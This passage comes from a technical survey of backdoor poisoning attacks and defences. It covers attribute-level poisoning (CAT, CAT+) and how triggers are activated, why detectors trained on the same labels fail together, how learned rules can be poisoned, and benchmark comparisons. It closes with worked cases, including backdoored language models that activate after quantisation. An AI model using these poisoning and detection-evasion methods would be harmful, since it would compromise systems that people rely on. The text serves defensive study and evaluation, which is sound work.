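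L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L(g_j(x), c_j).

The first term penalises wrong species predictions, the second penalises wrong attribute predictions, and λ sets the balance between them. Unlike DeepProbLog, the model learns its second stage from data, so an attacker who can alter the attribute labels can plant a backdoor in that stage.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, introduced such an attack, called CAT. The attacker leaves the training pictures unchanged but, in a small share of examples, sets a chosen group of attributes to fixed values and changes the species to the target. To keep the change inconspicuous, CAT picks the attributes that matter least for recognising the target. It marks them all as present if most attributes in the dataset are normally absent, and as absent otherwise. A stronger version, CAT+, adds one attribute at a time, choosing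 the attribute and value most strongly correlated with the target.

The researchers tested both on two sets of photographs, one of 200 bird species and one of 50 kinds of animal. The trigger used 20 of the 116 attributes for birds and 17 of the 85 for animals. Without an attack, accuracy was 80.70% for birds and 84.68% for animals.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR, CAT | ASR, CAT+ | Clean accuracy, CAT+ |
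|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 80.26% |
| Birds | 5% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 78.82% |
| Birds | 10% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 75.53% |
| Animals | 2% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 82.87% |
| Animals | 5% | 50.03% | 45.37% | 80.62% |
| Animals | 10% | 64.80% | 65.32% | 76.99% |

These figures are for one target class in each dataset, and the bird species was an unusually easy target. Lai and colleagues also published results for 50 bird species at a poisoning rate of 10%. The ASR of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, and the species in the table had the second-highest ASR. The average over all 50 was about 34% for CAT+ and 31% for CAT, so the large advantage of CAT+ on birds mostly disappears.

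A more serious limitation is that the researchers activated the backdoor by overwriting chosen attributes in g's predictions before passing them to f, whereas a real attacker can usually submit only a picture. The high success rates therefore show that f learned the backdoor, but not that an attacker could activate it with a picture. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe activation at run time as one of the main difficulties. The attacker must alter the picture so that g predicts all the trigger attributes, and the poisoned training data don't provide a way to do this, because their pictures are unaltered.

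Lai and colleagues trained another network to make these alterations. It produced the required attributes for 72.17% of pictures, and the ASR of CAT on birds fell only from 59.28% to 53.29%. They call this an initial demonstration and say that the altered pictures need to look more like the originals. For now, the attack combines a backdoor in f with something close to an adversarial example against g.

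The poisoned attributes are hard to spot by eye. Three computer vision experts examined 30 altered and 30 clean attribute lists and were right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. One complained that many of the genuine attributes were wrong too. Neural Cleanse also failed, missing the target species and wrongly flagging two others. This isn't surprising, since Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern of pixels and this trigger is a combination of attributes.

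Logical rules might be a better defence. For example, a rule that each bird has one bill shape would expose an attack that marks two as present. An attacker who knew the rules could choose attributes that satisfy them, so the benefit would depend on how many combinations the rules exclude.

### ConceptGuard

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, proposes a defence called ConceptGuard. It divides the attributes into groups and trains a separate classifier on each, so that no classifier receives the whole trigger.

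1. Convert the name or description of each attribute into a list of numbers that reflects its wording or meaning.
2. Use k-means to divide the attributes into m groups with similar descriptions.
3. Train one classifier per group, using all the examples but only that group's attributes.
4. Let the m classifiers vote on each new input.

The guarantee resembles the voting certificates for training data. A trigger of e attributes can touch at most e groups. If N_y classifiers vote for the winner y, and N_l for a rival l, the result should stand as long as

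e ≤ (N_y − max_l (N_l + [y > l]))/2,

where the bracket is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. Even when all the classifiers agree, this allows at most two trigger attributes with four groups and three with six. The main tests used four groups for birds and six for animals, against triggers of 20 and 17 attributes, so the guarantee covers none of those attacks.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats a classifier as clean if its group contains no trigger attributes. If the attacker marks some attributes of a sparrow and relabels it "albatross", a classifier that receives none of those attributes still trains on the wrong label, so its vote may differ from that of a classifier trained on clean data. The proof therefore works only if the attacker leaves the species labels correct, but the tested attacks changed them. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids this problem by dividing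 the training examples among its models, so each relabelled example reaches only one model.

The measured results are better than the guarantee. With 5% of the data poisoned, ConceptGuard reduced the ASR of CAT+ from 89.68% to 17.16% on birds and from 63.81% to 9.24% on animals, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But the results depend heavily and unpredictably on the number of groups. On animals, the ASR of CAT+ was 67.54% with five groups, slightly worse than with no defence, and the ASR of CAT was 48.77% with four groups, about the same as with no defence. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which number to avoid. With 10% of the bird data poisoned, CAT+ still succeeded between 28% and 57% of the time, depending on the number of groups.

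Lai and colleagues also report large reductions for 13 target species at a poisoning rate of 5%, but that comparison is unreliable. Their figures without the defence match those in the CAT paper for a rate of 10%, and some are listed under the wrong species. For example, the 95.11% given for species 48 is the CAT paper's result for species 52.

### Detectors that fail together

Detectors that check a main classifier can also be trained on the same poisoned labels. Suppose a customer has two stop-sign detectors, one based on shape and one on colour. Each is right 90% of the time, and half the signs are stop signs. Their agreement is better evidence if they rarely make the same mistakes.

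| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| About half shared | 85.3% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| All shared | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

In the second row, a common cause fools both detectors on 5% of inputs, and their other mistakes are independent. In the last row, the second detector adds nothing.

A backdoor makes this worse because the shared errors don't appear on clean data. The customer may test the detectors on clean data, find that their errors are independent, as in the first row, and conclude that two matching answers are almost always right. When the trigger is present, both detectors give the same wrong answer. In the weighting scheme that Gürel and colleagues used for traffic signs, a detector that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. The two compromised detectors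 together add 4.4 towards the wrong answer. If a third, equally accurate detector is clean and disagrees, the total falls only to 2.2, and the system still gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%.

Training on the same poisoned pictures doesn't necessarily corrupt every detector. If the attacker relabels a stickered stop sign "speed limit", but a person has separately labelled its shape "octagon", the shape detector still learns the correct shape. The danger is greater when developers derive the shape label from the class label, for instance by marking every speed-limit sign as round. The stop sign is then labelled round too, so the poisoned example satisfies all the rules.

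Developers do derive attribute labels from the class. Lai and colleagues report that most earlier work on the bird photographs gave all pictures of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. For another dataset, they filled in missing attributes at random, with probabilities based on how common each attribute was in the picture's class. If an attacker changes the class before this step, the developer will unknowingly create false attributes that match the false class.

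The closest direct evidence that checks can fail together is the driving experiment by Corallo and colleagues, in which every fact the rules used came from the same picture. The experiment didn't involve separately trained detectors, and the researchers leave tasks with several jointly manipulated inputs to future work. The case against detectors trained on the same poisoned labels therefore rests on the argument above.

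### Wrong rules and poisoned rules

Rules can also be false. "Every stop sign is an octagon" holds in many countries, but Japanese stop signs are triangles. If the rule has a weight, as in Gürel and colleagues' system, strong visual evidence can overcome it. Suppose the rule has a weight of 3 and the shape detector correctly finds no octagon. A classifier with a weight of 5.1 still gives "stop" a probability of 0.89, since 5.1 − 3 = 2.1. The classifier in the earlier example, with a weight of 2, would not overcome the rule. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, as Marconato and colleagues point out, an answer that violates the rules has a probability of exactly zero, however strong the visual evidence is.

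Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules automatically from data that nobody had attacked, and the rules still rejected some valid network records because the training examples didn't include every valid combination.

Their procedure deletes any rule that a training example breaks, so an attacker could remove a true rule with a single false record. For example, one poisoned record of SSH over UDP would delete the rule "UDP is only for DNS or NTP", and the attacker could then use SSH over UDP as a trigger. Requiring several counterexamples before deleting a rule would make this harder, but it would also keep more false rules whose exceptions are rare. An attacker who supplies the data could also leave out valid records so that a false rule survives and blocks legitimate traffic.

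Other methods might look for patterns that hold in most examples, and such methods could learn the backdoor itself. If all 100 stickered signs in a dataset are labelled "speed limit", the rule "sticker ⇒ speed limit" has no exceptions in that dataset. A system that adopted this rule would misclassify stickered stop signs even if its neural networks were clean, and a more accurate sticker detector would make the attack more reliable.

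These attacks are inferred from how the procedures work and are not measured results. According to Corallo and colleagues, earlier work lists symbolic knowledge among an attacker's possible targets but doesn't test concrete attacks on training.

A person can at least read a rule much more easily than a network's weights. The rule "sticker ⇒ speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who knows traffic signs. But automatic learning can produce thousands of rules, and a reviewer could easily fail to notice that an attacker had removed one.

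## Comparing the defences by assumption, evidence and cost

Each defence requires access or knowledge that the defender may not have, which limits the choice of methods. The table lists what each family of defences needs, what it assumes, and how it can fail.

| Defence | What the defender must hold | Assumption about the trigger | Assumption about the target output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
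| Filtering training data | The training set and control of training | Poisoned examples look unusual inside the network or are quick to learn | Poisoned examples gather in one or a few classes | Triggers that work together with the rest of the image; very little poison |
| Screening inputs | Query access, sometimes with probabilities and clean images | It keeps working when the rest of the input changes | The label stays the same | Faint, source-specific and input-dependent triggers |
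| Reconstructing triggers | The weights and usually some clean data | It is small, in pixels or after some transformation | One or a few labels, or a known kind of harm in text | All-to-all attacks; phrases missing from the list of candidates |
| Comparing models statistically | Many models known to be clean or backdoored | It leaves traces like those in the reference models | None | New kinds of backdoor; large models |
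| Repair | The weights and usually some clean data | It relies on neurons or weights that pruning or retraining will change | Usually none | Pruning-aware attacks; reactivation with an altered trigger |
| Certified training | The training set and enough computing power for many models | None for voting; a size limit for added noise | None | More poison than the certificate allows; low accuracy on hard tasks |
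| Logical rules | Correct rules and usually facts that the attacker can't change | Its form doesn't matter, but it must not corrupt everything the rules use | The rules forbid it in some or all contexts | Targets that the rules allow; untargeted attacks; several triggers |

Rules differ from the other defences mainly in what they assume about the target output. Most conventional defences try to detect or remove the trace that a trigger leaves in the data, the weights or the model's behaviour. Their success depends much more on the type of trigger, such as a sticker or a warp, than on whether the attacker wants "speed limit" or "yield". Rules leave the learned trigger in place and restrict which outputs it can cause. In the multiplication task, no trigger could produce 13, but the rules gave no protection against 0.

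Conventional defences mostly require computing time and some loss of accuracy on clean inputs, while rules require people's time, as Gürel and colleagues found with German traffic signs.

### Sixteen defences under the same conditions

Most results for conventional defences come from the people who invented them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers to examine how those people test their work. Of these papers, 181 came from nine leading conferences. The other two introduced STRIP and fine-pruning, which later papers often use for comparison.

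More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. According to the paper's conclusion, 73% used *only* the two small datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers used three datasets. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, so the introduction's claim that this almost never happens is too strong. Only about 5% reported running time. A low attack success rate (ASR) means little without clean accuracy, which was reported in about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences.

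Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They list 16 defences, although they give the number as 15 in parts of the paper. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four network designs, including a vision transformer. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus a test with no poisoning.

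Two defences did consistently well on MNIST: NAD, the repair method that uses a teacher network, and PDB, which plants the defender's own harmless backdoor during training. Performance fell on harder datasets. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and network designs. Without an attack or a defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

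| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 61.2% / 78.0% | 19.0% / 87.1% |
| NAD | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| PDB | 62.2% / 22.0% | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% / 17.9% | 14.4% / 11.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |

NAD reduced the ImageNet networks to an accuracy of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. The attack success rate (ASR) of 50% probably has nothing to do with the trigger, because it was also 50% without poisoning. A damaged network that always outputs the target label has an ASR of 100%, which can raise the average ASR.

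Metasift, from *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. It assumes that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them. It picks out roughly 5% of a dataset as safe, using two passes through the data and taking a few minutes. This subset is meant mainly as a starting point for other defences that need clean data.

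The same method was nearly useless on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was below 13% even without an attack. The size of the subset may explain the difference. Five per cent of CIFAR-100 is 25 pictures per class, far too few to train a good network. Five per cent of ImageNet-1K is more than 50 per class, but that is still too few to reach 71% from scratch. The ImageNet networks may have started from weights already trained on clean photographs, which would explain much of their accuracy. Metasift's result therefore needs repeating with networks trained only on the poisoned data.

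The type of trigger mattered most on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for the simpler triggers, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%, but they didn't stop Narcissus. Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace, reduced the ASR of Narcissus to about 22%, with an accuracy of about 53%. Incompatibility clustering failed even against a simple trigger, leaving BadNets with an ASR of 93.8%. Narcissus and AdvDoor barely worked on MNIST and ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so the evidence about these two attacks comes almost entirely from one dataset.

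Some defences worked much less well at higher poisoning rates. When the rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.5% to 20%, the ASR after Spectral Signatures rose from 41.4% to 95.3%. NAD and PDB seemed to improve between 1% and 5%, but this may be because the averages at rates above 1% apparently leave out Narcissus. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, because each class is only 1% of the dataset. Several defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU lowered it from about 80% to 39.6%, and NAD lowered it to 68.3%.

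Abad and colleagues tested detection separately, running Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, which disturbs a network's neurons to expose a backdoor, on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across different network designs but missed successful Narcissus attacks. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18, from the family of networks most papers use. UNICORN couldn't process MNIST's greyscale images without changes. As described, the test had no clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

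Running times varied widely. Spectral Signatures took about as long on clean models as on backdoored ones, while other methods ran faster or slower on clean models. PDB, incompatibility clustering and AIBD did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The 2,798 successful runs, which exclude those of Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, took over 170 days of computing. Few customers have the computing resources to try one defence after another in this way.

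Abad and colleagues ran all the defences with the default settings in their published code. They consider this the only fair choice but admit that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. When they repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly between runs for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was mostly stable.

A newer repair method may do better on large datasets. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports much lower ASR with little or no loss of accuracy on convolutional networks and vision transformers, including on ImageNet. These results come from the method's inventors, and the survey by Abad and colleagues is a good reason to wait for independent results.

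### Fine-pruning at different poisoning rates

Fine-pruning was not among the 16 defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison that includes it, and evaluated 11,492 pairs of attack and defence across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. Most defences removed the BadNets patch easily but struggled with Blended, and most did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

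On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased from 0.1% to 10%, so more poison did not always make the backdoor harder to remove. NAD and the repair version of Neural Cleanse followed the same pattern. All three methods retrain the network on clean data, in this case 5% of the training set.

To explain the pattern, Wu and colleagues looked at plain fine-tuning against a clean-label attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored network already labelled 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so it had little left to learn and fine-tuning barely changed how its neurons behaved. With 10% poisoned, it labelled only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed the network more and disrupted the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning barely moves the weights of a network that already handles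 clean images well.

Anti-Backdoor Learning depended even more on the poisoning rate. Against the same clean-label attack, none of the 500 images it set aside as suspicious were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. An attacker who expects either defence therefore has reason to poison fewer images, as long as the backdoor still works.

Fine-pruning has also had mixed results outside this benchmark. *CatBack* (2025) attacks models for tabular data. Pruning up to 90% of the neurons in certain layers and then fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one type of network on small two-class tasks, but not on larger datasets. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. Fine-pruning hardly weakened one class of them, which is unsurprising because such triggers exploit neurons that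 the network needs for its normal task.

### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

The figures for conventional defences and for rules come from separate studies, so they don't show which defence is better. FT-SAM left an average ASR of 2.47% on CIFAR-10, and DeepProbLog's rules left 7.9% for a sum of 0.

The attacks differed in strength even without a defence. In tests by Abad and colleagues, WaNet succeeded on only 34% to 48% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, while BadNets succeeded on at least 97%. An ASR of 35% after a defence could therefore be a large reduction for BadNets but no reduction for WaNet.

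The studies also measure ASR over different inputs. Corallo and colleagues include only test inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before they added the trigger, which leaves out roughly one scene in six in the driving task. Other researchers usually count every input from outside the target class, whether or not the model classified it correctly. The assumptions about the attacker differ as well. The rule-based experiments didn't let the attacker alter the context, while a test of NAD or FT-SAM has no context to alter.

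Most importantly, a successful repair restores the correct label, whereas the rules in the addition task mostly prevented the answer 0 but left most answers to triggered inputs wrong.

Accuracy on triggered inputs, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is a better common measure. They found that the gap between how often a defence stops the model from predicting the attacker's target class and how often it restores the correct class was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

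A fair experiment would test one backdoored network alone, after repair, with rules, and with both repair and rules, using the same triggers and reporting robust accuracy each time. Much of the material already exists. The BackdoorBench repository offers backdoored models and the matching triggered images for download, and the benchmark's datasets include German traffic signs, for which Gürel and colleagues have written some rules.

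### A traffic-sign classifier with an independent map

The cases that follow apply these results to three kinds of system. They are worked examples, not experiments.

Suppose a carmaker buys a finished sign classifier and has a separate map of stop sign locations. The carmaker has the weights and can easily collect clean photographs, so it can search for a small trigger and repair the network. It can't filter the supplier's training data or obtain a training certificate. It can also use the map to add a rule that the car stops wherever the map lists a stop sign, whatever the classifier reports.

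Repair and rules combine well here. Imagine that a repair leaves the sticker working on 10% of stop signs and that the map lists 95% of them. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the car misses

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or one stickered stop sign in 200. An attacker who has seen the map can destroy the independence by putting stickers only on signs that it omits, such as temporary ones at roadworks. There the rule does nothing, and the car misses one in ten.

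The map must also come from a separate source. If the carmaker builds it from the reports of cars that use the same classifier, the map may be missing the same stickered signs that the car misses. If the map is outdated, the car will stop for signs that no longer exist. Giving the rule a weight reduces this problem but also gives a backdoored classifier more influence.

The carmaker should repair the classifier first and test it with the rules switched off, because Zhu, Liang and Wu found that backdoors often survive repair. If it tests only the whole system, the map will correct most of the errors and could hide a surviving backdoor, which would then reappear wherever the map has a gap.

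If the system derives its answers from concepts, the carmaker should also fine-tune on labelled concepts, to avoid creating reasoning shortcuts.

Combining the two defences helps less when the map only narrows the choice of sign. The attack by Doan and colleagues can produce any class, so an attacker who knows the map can pick a wrong sign that the rules permit. Pruning is a poor backup in this case, because when Doan and colleagues pruned their backdoored networks, clean accuracy fell considerably faster than the attack success rate at every stage.

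### An open-ended image labeller

Rules help much less in a photo service that can attach any of 10,000 labels to a picture. Almost any object can appear in almost any scene, so the rules would permit most targets in most contexts, and reachability would be close to 100%. A rule such as "a chihuahua is a dog" catches a picture labelled "chihuahua" but not "dog". An attacker can satisfy that rule by choosing "dog" as the target or by planting both labels.

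Outside information doesn't help much either. The time and place stored with a photo could rule out a few labels, but the person who uploads the photo can usually edit that metadata.

The service therefore has to rely on conventional defences. If it trains its own model, it can filter the data, and Metasift's result on ImageNet-1K makes that method worth trying. It can also screen uploaded pictures and repair the finished network. Reconstructing triggers is possible but slow. At the 14.6 seconds per label that Neural Cleanse needed for faces, 10,000 labels would take about 41 hours, and larger images would take longer. Voting among separately trained models would probably reduce accuracy too much, as it did on CIFAR-10.

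Rules become useful again if only a few labels have serious consequences. Suppose the service automatically publishes any picture the model labels "safe". It could require a second model, trained on data from another source, to agree first. An attacker would then have to compromise both models to get a forbidden picture published. The other 9,999 labels would be no better protected, so the service would still need to repair the main model.

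### A downloaded language model

A company that downloads a language model usually has the weights but not the training data or a clean copy for comparison. It can check where the model came from, scan for memorised triggers, try a list of likely tokens, and fine-tune the model on clean text. The BackdoorLLM benchmark includes a toolkit with seven defences, which makes it easier to try several.

A clean scan would be weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues note that detectors score well on standard benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they reliably find backdoors in practice. They test this by varying how the attacker plants the backdoor, which the defender can't control.

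The company should also test the version of the model that it will run. The evaluation of the logit-margin method on image networks included backdoors that appear only after quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) and one that appears only after pruning. Companies often quantise language models to run them on cheaper hardware. If similar attacks work on language models, a scan of the original file could miss the backdoor, and pruning the model as a precaution could activate it.

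Rules can't cover everything a language model might write, but they can restrict the actions its output can cause. For example, if an assistant handles refunds, a separate program could check each refund against the order database and reject any that exceeds the price paid. Like the map, the database is trusted context that the model can't change. A trigger could still make the assistant approve undeserved refunds, up to the full price of each order. A daily cap would limit the total loss.

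The refund rule protects the money even if every repair has failed, so the company should put it in place first. Repair can help with harmful text, such as an insulting reply or false advice about a product, which the refund rule does not cover. After any repair or update, the company should rerun its ordinary refund tests, because fine-tuning can change how the model fills in the order number and amount that the rule depends on.
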